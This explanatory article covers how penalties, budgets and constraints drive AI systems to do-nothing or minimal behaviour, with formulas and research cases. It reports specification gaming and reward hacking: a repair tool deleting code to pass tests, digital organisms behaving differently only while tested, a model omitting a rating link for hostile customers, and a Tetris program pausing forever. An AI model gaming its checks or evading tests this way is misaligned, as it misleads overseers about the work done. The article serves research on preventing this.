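# Doing less to score more: how penalties, budgets and constraints lead AI systems to minimal behaviour

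## What it means to do less and score more

A legged robot that loses points for moving can learn to stand still. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They were training ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk at a commanded speed, and it stood still when they set a high penalty on the torque and speed of its joints.

Designers across artificial intelligence often attach a penalty or a limit to something they want less of, such as words, energy, tool calls or mistakes. A system that learns by raising its score may then end up doing almost nothing. A language model might shrink its answers to one word or refuse to answer, and a program might delete the work it was meant to do. A system follows a do-nothing policy when it takes no action, gives an empty answer or always refuses. Degenerate minimum is the wider term for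 any minimal behaviour that scores well, or that training fails to move away from, even though the system has not done the task.

### Rewards, policies and groups of answers

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, an agent (such as a robot's controller or a language model) receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations, usually with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, often counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Engineers also describe the same problem using cost, which is reward with its sign reversed. The best score is then the lowest cost, which is where the "minimum" in "degenerate minimum" comes from.

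A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Every token takes computation, so the token count is a fair measure of how much computation it takes to produce an answer. Reasoning models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give the answer. The chain is usually much longer than the answer.

Many experiments on these models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper, and each answer gets a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, while other terms in the objective keep the model from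 changing too much at once. For example, if a group has two correct answers that score 1 and two wrong answers that score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Training can therefore reinforce a bad answer if the others scored worse. This matters a lot when the score also depends on length.

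### Penalties, constraints and budgets

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of something unwanted, such as a token, a joule or an error. The penalty weight, usually written λ or α, sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. A length penalty subtracts reward for each token. A conditional penalty applies only when the system has done the task, for example when its answer is correct.

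A constraint is a limit that the policy must meet, whereas a penalty lowers the policy's score for a behaviour without ruling it out. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the standard form of a constraint in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The designer defines a cost function separate from the reward and sets a threshold for it. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at or below the threshold. A budget is a constraint on something the system uses up, such as a maximum number of steps, tool calls or tokens.

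In practice the terms overlap. Truncation, the simplest way to limit length, cuts an answer off at a fixed number of tokens. *DLER* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, treats truncation as a length penalty. An answer cut off before it reaches its result gets no reward for correctness, so the limit also acts as a penalty.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safety research, came with an example of how penalties differ from constraints. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a penalty, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

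The fine can also be so high that leaving the car parked is the most profitable choice. Ray and colleagues write that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. The range of penalties that avoids both errors can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compared fixed penalty weights on a simulated task called Ant-Circle. At a weight of 1, the policies maximized reward but violated the constraint heavily. At a weight of 5, they kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

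Designers also have a mathematical reason to set penalty weights high. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, a smooth penalty typically matches the original constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Enforcing the constraint therefore often requires a large weight, which can make behaviour overly conservative.

Constraints remove the need to guess the right size of penalty, but they still allow a policy of doing nothing. A parked car has no collisions, so it meets any collision limit. Only the reward for trips favours driving, and the training process has to find that reward before it can affect what the car learns.

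Designers can rarely drop penalties and limits altogether, because they add them for good reasons. With language models, the usual reason is to save money and time, since reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. On a robot, a penalty for effort saves energy and reduces wear on the hardware, and Hwangbo and colleagues found that too small a penalty produced unnatural motions. Safety is the main reason for Ray and colleagues, who argue that engineers already think of safety as keeping a system away from hazards, which is naturally expressed as a limit. One of their examples is that a question-answering system should not give false or misleading answers about medical emergencies. A penalty on wrong answers serves that aim, but a system can also avoid the penalty by giving an empty answer.

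### Three forms of the failure

The most familiar form in language models is shrunken output. The system still answers, but its answer, or the reasoning before it, becomes too short to do the job. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) observed this when training models to reason more briefly and named it "length collapse".

Other systems take fewer actions. ANYmal stood still, and *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same tendency in a second four-legged robot, because standing satisfies several penalty terms at once. Sometimes a system only has to skip one action. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test in which a language model plays a customer service agent told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. A customer without the link cannot leave a bad rating, so the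 test measures how much more often the model leaves it out when the customer is belligerent than when the customer is friendly.

Trivial designs arise when a system produces an object, such as a program or a plan, and an automatic check scores it. If the check counts faults, an empty object gets the best score because it has none. For example, a program that must leave no errors in a list can pass by emptying the list.

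### Specification gaming

All of this is close to a better-known problem called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled, hitting the same blocks, instead of finishing the race.

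The boat is very active, so specification gaming doesn't always mean doing less. The degenerate minimum is the type of specification gaming in which the easiest way to satisfy the objective is to do hardly any work.

Some degenerate minima, however, are not specification gaming on a strict definition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and if it scores highly. The standing robot's behaviour was unintended, but it may well not score highly. Hwangbo and colleagues call standing a good *local* minimum, meaning that it beats similar policies, because a first clumsy step takes effort and brings little speed. When they started training with reduced penalties and raised them gradually, the robot learned to walk and kept walking as the penalties neared full strength. This suggests that a better policy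 existed but that training under heavy penalties from the start could not reach it.

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* makes a similar distinction for language models. It classes length collapse as reward hacking, and uses "training collapse" for runs where reward and token count both fall sharply. The distinction matters because developers have to change the reward if inaction is the best-scoring policy, but changing the training process may be enough if training has only got stuck there.

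### Telling failure from efficiency

Doing less is often what the designer wanted, so a short answer or a still robot does not by itself show that something went wrong. A workable test is whether the system still did the task as well as the designer would want for the resources it used.

A shorter correct answer passes. *DLER* cut the length of its models' outputs by over 70% while beating the accuracy of all previous baselines, and few designers would want the longer outputs back. The ANYmal robot also passes once it has learned to walk. Its learned controller used less torque than the best earlier controller for the same robot (8.23 against 11.7 newton-metres on average) and less mechanical power (78.1 against 97.3 watts). It also followed commands more closely, with an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second against 0.231.

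Doing less can be acceptable even when it loses some performance. Giving up a point of accuracy to halve a model's running cost might be worthwhile in a shopping assistant and unacceptable in a clinic. The acceptable loss depends on what the designer would willingly give up. The penalty weight in the code is only an attempt to express that preference. If the designer sets it too high, a robot may stand still even though the designer doesn't want it to.

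Researchers sometimes define the test numerically. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training for shorter reasoning, counts a run as collapsed when the average length of the reasoning falls below a threshold set for the task, for example 500 tokens on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. Short reasoning with steady accuracy does not count, and neither does a brief dip in accuracy. This is a sensible working rule, though it treats accuracy as all the designer wanted.

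The reward alone cannot show whether a system has done the work, as a small experiment demonstrates. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a room of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin, which takes several actions, or cover it with a rug, which takes one. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Osei wrote one policy that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their sensor scores were nearly identical, at 24.0 for covering and 23.9 for delivering. Only a separate count of deliveries distinguished them. The covering policy delivered nothing, while the other delivered 3.6 units of dirt on average.

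Osei also proves that a hard limit would give a guarantee in this room. If the robot may cover or abandon at most K units of dirt, its real deliveries are at least the sensor's gain minus K in every episode. The limit rules out most of the cheating but does not prevent idleness, because a robot that never moves also satisfies the guarantee, with no gain on the sensor and no deliveries.

Some cases will be disputed, because the test depends on what a designer would want, and designers can disagree or be unsure. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and, at the other, a celebrated move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to distinguish between the two types. Abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or for safety, passes the test whenever the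 designer would rather have no answer than a guess.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Osei describes the existing evidence on specification gaming as largely observational, meaning that someone noticed after the fact that a system had exploited its reward. These case reports show that a failure can happen and often make the mechanism easy to see. They don't show how common the failure is, because people write up only the surprising runs.

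A controlled experiment can show that a penalty caused a change in behaviour, because only the penalty differs between training runs. It is unclear how far the results generalize, since Osei trained the learning agents on a single fixed layout and Ant-Circle is a simulation.

In a benchmark audit, the auditor submits empty or do-nothing answers and records how much credit they receive. This tests the benchmark itself and doesn't establish whether any real system has learned to collect that credit.

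Observing products in use comes closest to capturing what people experience, and with enough data it can show how often a behaviour occurs. It is weakest at identifying causes, because an outsider who does not know how a company rewarded its model can count refusals and clipped answers but can only infer that a penalty produced them.

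## Theory: when the smallest effort becomes the best policy

A penalty can lead to inaction because the penalty for working exceeds the reward, because training gets stuck near zero effort, or because ending a task early avoids the penalty for continuing. Simple formulas show how each happens.

Suppose a system chooses how much effort e to spend on a task. Effort could mean tokens written, energy used or tool calls made. Let p(e) be the chance that the system succeeds with that effort. Success earns a reward of 1, and the penalty weight λ acts as a price for each unit of effort. The expected reward is then

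V(e) = p(e) − λe

### The break-even price

A system that does nothing pays nothing, so its expected reward is V(0) = p(0). This can be above zero, since a model sometimes guesses the right answer without thinking. Spending effort e beats doing nothing only if p(e) − λe is greater than p(0), which is the same as

λ < (p(e) − p(0)) / e

The right-hand side is the average gain in the chance of success per unit of effort. It varies with e, and its largest value is the break-even value of λ. Doing nothing is the best policy when λ is above this value, but at least one level of effort does better when λ is below it.

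Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0001 for each token of thinking. It gets an easy question right 10% of the time without thinking and 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens. It never gets a hard question right without thinking, but succeeds 50% of the time after 10,000 tokens. On the easy question, the penalty for thinking is 0.1, which leaves an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for answering at once. On the hard question, the penalty is 1.0, which leaves −0.5, compared with 0. Thinking stops being worthwhile once the penalty per token exceeds 0.0008 on the easy question or 0.00005 on the hard one. If a designer applies the same per-token penalty to every question and gradually raises it, the model stops thinking about the hard question first.

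Dropping the hard question scores higher, so better training would not fix this. A lower penalty per token would, but at any penalty under 0.00005, a model that wastes 1,000 tokens on the easy question loses less than 0.05. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the same dilemma. A penalty with a fixed weight can exceed the reward for long, correct reasoning on hard problems, and a weight low enough for those problems is often too low for easy ones.

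Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained a model with a uniform length penalty and split the MATH-500 questions by whether the model solved them more than 75% of the time. As training went on, accuracy stayed high on the easier questions but dropped sharply on the harder ones.

Average scores can hide the loss. Suppose 90% of questions are like the easy one and 10% are like the hard one. A model that thinks about all of them gets 86% right and uses 1,900 tokens on average. If it gives up on the hard ones, it fails all of them, but the averages make this look like a reasonable trade because accuracy falls only to 81% while token use drops by more than half, to 900.

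One remedy is to reduce the length penalty on harder questions. Feng and colleagues estimate difficulty from the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, and their penalty shrinks towards zero as that share does. This also helps when a model has started giving minimal answers, because its lower success rate on a question reduces the penalty and makes longer attempts worthwhile again.

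### Stuck near zero effort

A system can also get stuck doing nothing when that is far from the best policy, because training usually changes behaviour in small steps, each to something similar that scores a little higher.

Suppose the chance of success is e²/(1 + e²) and the price is 0.2, so that

V(e) = e²/(1 + e²) − 0.2e

| Effort e | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
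| Chance of success | 0 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Expected reward V(e) | 0 | −0.008 | −0.010 | −0.002 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The best effort is about 1.8, where V is about 0.40, and the penalty per unit of effort is well below the break-even level, which is 0.5 for this curve. But the slope of V at zero is −0.2, because the first bit of effort is penalised and achieves almost nothing. A system that starts below an effort of about 0.1 scores higher by doing slightly less, so small steps take it back to zero, while one that starts above 0.1 scores higher by doing more and climbs towards 1.8. Zero effort is therefore a local maximum of the reward, or a local minimum of the cost, which is how Hwangbo and colleagues described their standing robot.

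The trap arises because the success curve starts flat, then rises steeply and levels off. If success rose fastest at the start, as with e/(1 + e), the slope of V at zero would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so small steps would lead away from inaction. With such a curve, zero effort is a local maximum only when it is also the best policy.

Many tasks plausibly have the flat start. Half of a step does not move a robot forward, and half of a proof rarely gives the right answer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which studies length penalties for reasoning models, reports that accuracy collapses when answers are shorter than a threshold that depends on the model's capacity. Below such a threshold, a slightly longer answer incurs a larger penalty without being noticeably more accurate.

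This picture also explains why it can help to start with a low penalty and raise it gradually, as Hwangbo and colleagues did. At a penalty of 0.02, the edge of the trap is at an effort of about 0.01, so even a system that starts at 0.05 escapes and moves toward the best effort for that penalty, about 4.5. As the designer raises the penalty to 0.2, the best effort falls to 1.8, and the system can follow it down without entering the trap.

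### Ending early

In many tasks the system can also affect how long the task lasts. Suppose a simulated robot loses 0.1 points at every time step, and a run ends when it falls or after 100 steps. It scores −10 if it lasts all 100 steps and −0.1 if it falls on the first. Even a 1-point bonus for lasting all 100 steps only raises that score to −9, so falling at once is still much better.

The designer could add a penalty for falling, but without a reward for finishing, that penalty would have to be more than 9.9 to make survival worthwhile. The alternative is to reward the robot for each step it stays up. But if that reward is larger than the penalty for each step, the robot can accumulate reward by standing still until time runs out.

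A well-known example in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, shows both effects. An agent starts in a corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall on one square, and moves one square at a time. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.2. Two squares are exits that end the run, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each of the remaining squares gives the same small reward or penalty each time the agent is in it.

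The best policy depends on the size of the penalty per step. At 0.04, the agent takes a long way round to avoid slipping into the −1 exit. Between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk. Above about 1.6, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. If each step instead gives a positive reward, the agent avoids both exits and stays in the grid forever.

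Gao (2021) works through these policies square by square in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. Under the highest charge, the path from the starting corner leads to the −1 exit. The best policy is to take the nearest exit from every square except one beside the −1 exit, where heading for the +1 exit is still better on average.

As before, the threshold is the penalty at which two options are worth the same. If moves never slipped, the agent could reach the +1 exit in five moves and the −1 exit in four. With a penalty of c per step, the two routes would be worth 1 − 5c and −1 − 4c, so the −1 exit would be the better choice once c exceeded 2. Because moves can slip, the actual threshold is lower, at about 1.6.

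A step penalty too small to make an early exit worthwhile for an expert can still make it attractive to a beginner. Hahsler, in *MDP*, simulated the same grid with a penalty of 0.04 per step. A randomly chosen policy scored −4 in all 1,000 runs because it wandered until the simulation stopped it after 100 moves. The best policy averaged about 0.74. Walking straight into the −1 exit is much better than scoring −4, so a system that learns from its own clumsy attempts could well learn to exit early before it learns to succeed.

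Discounting, which makes later rewards count less, adds to the problem because effort usually comes first and success comes last. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each with a penalty of 0.006, and ends with a reward of 1. Without discounting, finishing scores 0.4. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the final reward is worth about 0.37 at the start, while the penalties add up to about 0.38. Finishing now scores slightly below zero, so a system that can quit without penalty scores higher by quitting.

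### Constraints and the do-nothing policy

A designer who sets a limit instead of a price has a different mathematical problem, called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, such as the textbook grid, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. The constrained version adds the cost function and limit that Ray and colleagues use. With J_R for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C for its expected total cost and d for the limit, the problem is to

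maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. Whether the do-nothing policy is feasible depends on what the cost function counts. If it counts torque, tokens or collisions, doing nothing meets any limit, as in the parked car example. If inaction adds to the cost, as it does when the limit is on late deliveries, doing nothing can break the limit.

A do-nothing policy that meets the constraints is optimal only if no other feasible policy earns more reward. Training may still end at this policy when a better one exists, and the usual guarantees do not rule that out. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that its training method converges to a feasible policy under certain assumptions, one of which is that the local minima of the cost signal guiding training are feasible. The paper's example is a robot with a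 limit on its average torque. Using no torque meets the limit and is a local minimum of the cost, so the assumption is plausible. But a robot that never moves would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion. Tessler and colleagues note that stronger assumptions could ensure the best policy, but that these do not hold in practice.

### How training adjusts the price

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a price. The Lagrangian, a formula that combines the reward and the limit, is

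L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximizing this is the same as training with an ordinary penalty. The difference is that training also adjusts λ, which in this setting is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the algorithm measures the policy's cost and replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never below zero. Tessler and colleagues update the policy faster than the price, so that the policy has time to respond.

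An adjusted penalty weight can work much better than a fixed one. When Tessler and colleagues penalised simulated robots for torque at a fixed weight of 0.1, the humanoid earned its highest reward of any setting, but a running robot called HalfCheetah ended with a reward of −0.4. With an adjusted weight, HalfCheetah earned 1,547, though it slightly exceeded the torque limit.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that the method of adjusting the price reaches the optimal policy given unlimited data, because these problems have no duality gap. Without a duality gap, the highest value of the Lagrangian at the right price equals the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The result assumes that training finds the true maximum at each price, but small steps can fail to do that, as the trap in the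 earlier example shows.

Even the right penalty per token does not always lead to the best policy. Suppose a model faces only the hard question from before, with a limit of 5,000 tokens on average. The best policy within that limit is to think for 10,000 tokens half the time and answer at once otherwise, which succeeds 25% of the time. The matching penalty is the break-even value of 0.00005 per token. Thinking every time scores highest if the penalty is slightly lower, and never thinking scores highest if it is slightly higher. As training adjusts the penalty, the model may swing between these two policies without settling on the mixture.

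An average limit can also lead a model to neglect hard questions. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models under an average token budget so that they can use more tokens on difficult problems than on simple ones. The budget allows this, but the best policy uses tokens where each one raises the success rate most. If half the questions are like the easy one, half are like the hard one, and the limit averages 2,000 tokens, the best policy is to think about every easy question and only 30% of the hard ones. The success rate on the hard questions then falls from 50% to 15%.

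### When the price overshoots

The multiplier depends on the sum of all past violations, so it falls slowly. Suppose the limit on cost is 25, the step size is 0.01, and the cost stays at 45 for ten rounds. The multiplier rises by 0.2 each round and reaches 2. If the cost then drops to exactly 25, the multiplier stays at 2. To bring it down to 1, the system would have to run below the limit, for example for 20 rounds at a cost of 20, and would be more cautious than the designer asked for throughout. If 2 is above the break-even value, the best policy is to do nothing until the multiplier falls below that value.

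The penalty weight λ will eventually fall back towards zero, but the system may not recover. In the earlier example with a flat start, the slope at zero effort is −λ, which becomes zero when λ does. The slope then favours neither inaction nor effort, so the system has to discover by chance that a larger effort earns reward.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analyse the overshoot with ideas from control engineering. The standard update is what engineers call integral control, because it adds up past errors, and integral control on its own tends to oscillate. In most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit and was slow to settle. Their remedy is PID control, a common method in engineering, which sets the price from three quantities:

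- the current amount by which the cost exceeds the limit (the proportional part)
- the accumulated excess over past rounds (the integral part)
- any recent rise in the cost (the derivative part)

The proportional part shrinks as soon as the cost improves, so the penalty weight starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative part raises the weight when the cost is rising, which can prevent a violation. In the experiments, adding the proportional part damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings.

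Speeding up the standard update with a large step size did not work as well. It removed the oscillations in cost, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. A large multiplier also leaves little room for learning the task. Stooke and colleagues rescale each update so that the reward gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gets the rest. When the multiplier λ is 9, the reward's weight is only 0.1.

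Agents trained with PID control can still become too cautious. Girstl and colleagues compared constrained methods in a simulated grid with one, two or three rooms. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.01 per step, and had a limit of five steps in forbidden cells. With one room, agents trained with PID methods reached the goal within the limit in over 80% of runs by the end of training. With two rooms, agents trained with several methods, including one with PID control, overcorrected for the forbidden cells and got stuck in corners. Other methods, including that of Tessler and colleagues, got stuck in local optima.

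In this grid, an agent that sits in a corner for the maximum 1,000 steps scores −10, while an agent can reach the goal in fewer than 100 steps and score above zero. Idling was far from optimal, so the fault lay in training. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the methods explored too little, because their own agents, which took a random action 25% of the time, found the way round. The comparison somewhat favours their approach, because they tuned it and ran most of the others with default settings.

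### Comparing the forms of penalty

So far the penalty has been additive, so effort reduces the reward whether or not the system succeeds. A conditional penalty applies only to successes, which makes the expected reward p(e)(1 − λe). The table shows when doing nothing is the best policy under each penalty and under the two kinds of limit.

| Form | Objective | Doing nothing is best when |
|---|---|---|
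| Additive penalty | maximize p(e) − λe | λ is above (p(e) − p(0)) / e for every effort |
| Conditional penalty | maximize p(e)(1 − λe) | λ is above (p(e) − p(0)) / (e × p(e)) for every effort |
| Limit on effort | maximize p(e) with e at most B | no permitted effort raises the chance of success |
| Required minimum of success | minimize e with p(e) at least C | p(0) is already at least C |

A conditional penalty divides the break-even ratio by the chance of success, so it helps most on hard tasks. The ratio doubles from 0.00005 to 0.0001 for the hard question, and rises tenfold for a question the model solves only 10% of the time. If doing nothing never succeeds, a conditional penalty also removes the trap at zero effort, because a failed attempt incurs no penalty and any chance of success is a gain.

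Lucky guesses weaken this protection. If the hard question had four options, a model could guess correctly 25% of the time without thinking or incurring any penalty. The break-even penalty would then fall back to 0.00005.

Conditional penalties also do not apply to wrong answers, so a model has no reason to stop when it is making no progress. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by penalizing wrong answers at a fixed rate and correct answers at a rate that falls as questions get harder. An answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing always receives the full penalty. Penalizing wrong answers could again encourage models to give up, but the penalty applies only to answers close to the maximum length, so a model can think for a long time before incurring it.

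A free allowance of this kind also helps with additive penalties. Liu and colleagues first tried a penalty that kept falling as answers got shorter, even below the budget, which drove the model to extremely short responses. They replaced it with one that is zero for any answer within the budget. The model then gains nothing by shortening an answer that is already within the budget, so the reward no longer slopes downward at zero effort.

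Liu and colleagues also put a ceiling on the multiplier, as *Leash* (2025) does in a similar method. They choose the ceiling so that a correct answer of any permitted length still scores above a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. But a model has to decide whether to keep thinking before it knows whether it will succeed, so the ceiling doesn't always make a long attempt worthwhile. At a multiplier of 0.8, which is below the ceiling, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0.2 and a wrong one scores −0.8. If each is equally likely, the attempt scores −0.3 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a short wrong answer.

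The most direct way to address the problem is to require a minimum level of success. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by minimizing the length of answers while keeping performance at or above a threshold C. Doing nothing is then allowed only if it meets the threshold. The multiplier now rises when performance falls short, so if it overshoots, the result is too much effort rather than too little.

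The designer still has to choose the threshold well. If it is higher than the system can reach, no policy can meet it. If it applies to the average over all questions, success on easy ones can make up for failure on hard ones. If the easy and hard questions from before are equally common, a model that never attempts a hard one still gets 45% right overall and would meet any threshold up to that level. Separate minimums for easy and hard questions would prevent this.

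Measuring success and cost together gives similar protection when researchers compare finished systems. Girstl and colleagues use a "safe goal count", which counts only the runs that reach the goal within the cost limit, so an agent that stays safely in a corner scores zero.

### What the formulas leave open

These formulas assume that p(e) is known, but a developer rarely knows it before training, and it changes as the system learns. A robot that cannot yet walk gains little from any amount of effort, so its break-even penalty is close to zero. The same penalty might be harmless once the robot can walk. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the system improves, how widely it explores and how the penalty changes during training.

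Developers often cannot tell from the final behaviour whether the reward or the training process is at fault. The most direct check is to score the do-nothing policy and a competent policy under the same reward. The reward is at fault only if doing nothing scores higher. However, developers may not have a competent policy to test.

Starting training from a competent policy and checking whether it lasts is a less reliable test. In the earlier example with a flat start, doing nothing is the best policy when the penalty is 0.6 per unit of effort. Yet a system that is already working can settle at an effort of about 0.8, where it scores −0.09, because slightly less effort would score worse.

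Chance also affects how much effort a run ends up making. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of effort, two runs with identical settings could start at efforts of 0.09 and 0.12. Small steps would take the first to zero and the second to 1.8, and the starting point can't be predicted from the reward formula.

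## Case reports: programs and designs that pass by doing nothing useful

Many reports of minimal solutions come from digital evolution, a family of search methods that imitates breeding. The search starts with a population of candidates, such as programs or robot bodies, and scores each one with a fitness function. It then copies the best ones with random changes to make the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the people running such searches. In several, the winning candidate did none of the intended work.

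Some of these winners passed only because the test never checked that they had done the work. Others also gained from a score that explicitly penalized something like running time or energy use, which falls when a program does less. A better test fixes the missing check, but a penalty still rewards skipping any work the test doesn't cover.

### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg repairs faulty programs by digital evolution. The user supplies tests, and the fitness function counts how many a modified program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The program would have failed a test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

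Another experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched target output stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and to others in the population, although they were all still broken.

These two cases could be flukes, but a later study counted how often repair tools delete what they should fix. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined published patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. It calls a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it repairs the defect.

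| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but only five patches were correct, and they fixed just two of the defects. About 95% of the plausible patches only deleted a line or block of code, or inserted a command that exited a function or the whole program early.

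The other 304 GenProg patches gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs. The tools had accepted them because many of the test scripts didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which usually signals success. The script for the programming language PHP ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP could pass.

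Most of the plausible patches removed functionality, even though they had passed a real check of the output. Typically, one test triggered a defect in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made the whole suite pass. Some patches removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Others left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

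Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. GenProg's more elaborate search therefore did no better than deletion on these defects. Kali's three correct patches show that removing code is sometimes the right repair.

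Stronger tests stopped GenProg from producing bad patches but did not lead it to good ones. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests, it produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch these patches, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could seldom construct the right fix. Another repair tool, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could construct only three of those patches.

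The fitness function also gave the search little guidance. Most defects had just one failing test, so the unrepaired program already passed all the others, and a partial repair scored no higher. The same lack of early gains can trap a system near zero effort, but here deleting code was a quick way to reach the top score.

### Idle organisms and a paused game

Another account that Lehman and colleagues collected describes digital organisms that were inactive only during a test. Charles Ofria was studying how these organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that were faster than their parents. Copying rates held steady at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms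 had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed because the test removed only organisms that were too fast.

Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment, which helped but was not enough. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

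Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object without identifying any. Putting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

The same failure can occur in a game when standing still looks like progress. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that learns to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. The program finds values in the console's memory that tend to rise during the recording, such as the score or the level number, and treats further rises as winning. It then tries many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and picks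 the ones that do best by this measure.

The program was terrible at Tetris, in which the player arranges falling blocks into complete lines. It never completed a line, perhaps because placing a block immediately earns a few points, which rewards stacking blocks quickly over fitting them together. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never resumed it. It had learned from the recording to press the start button, which players need for the menus and which also pauses the game.

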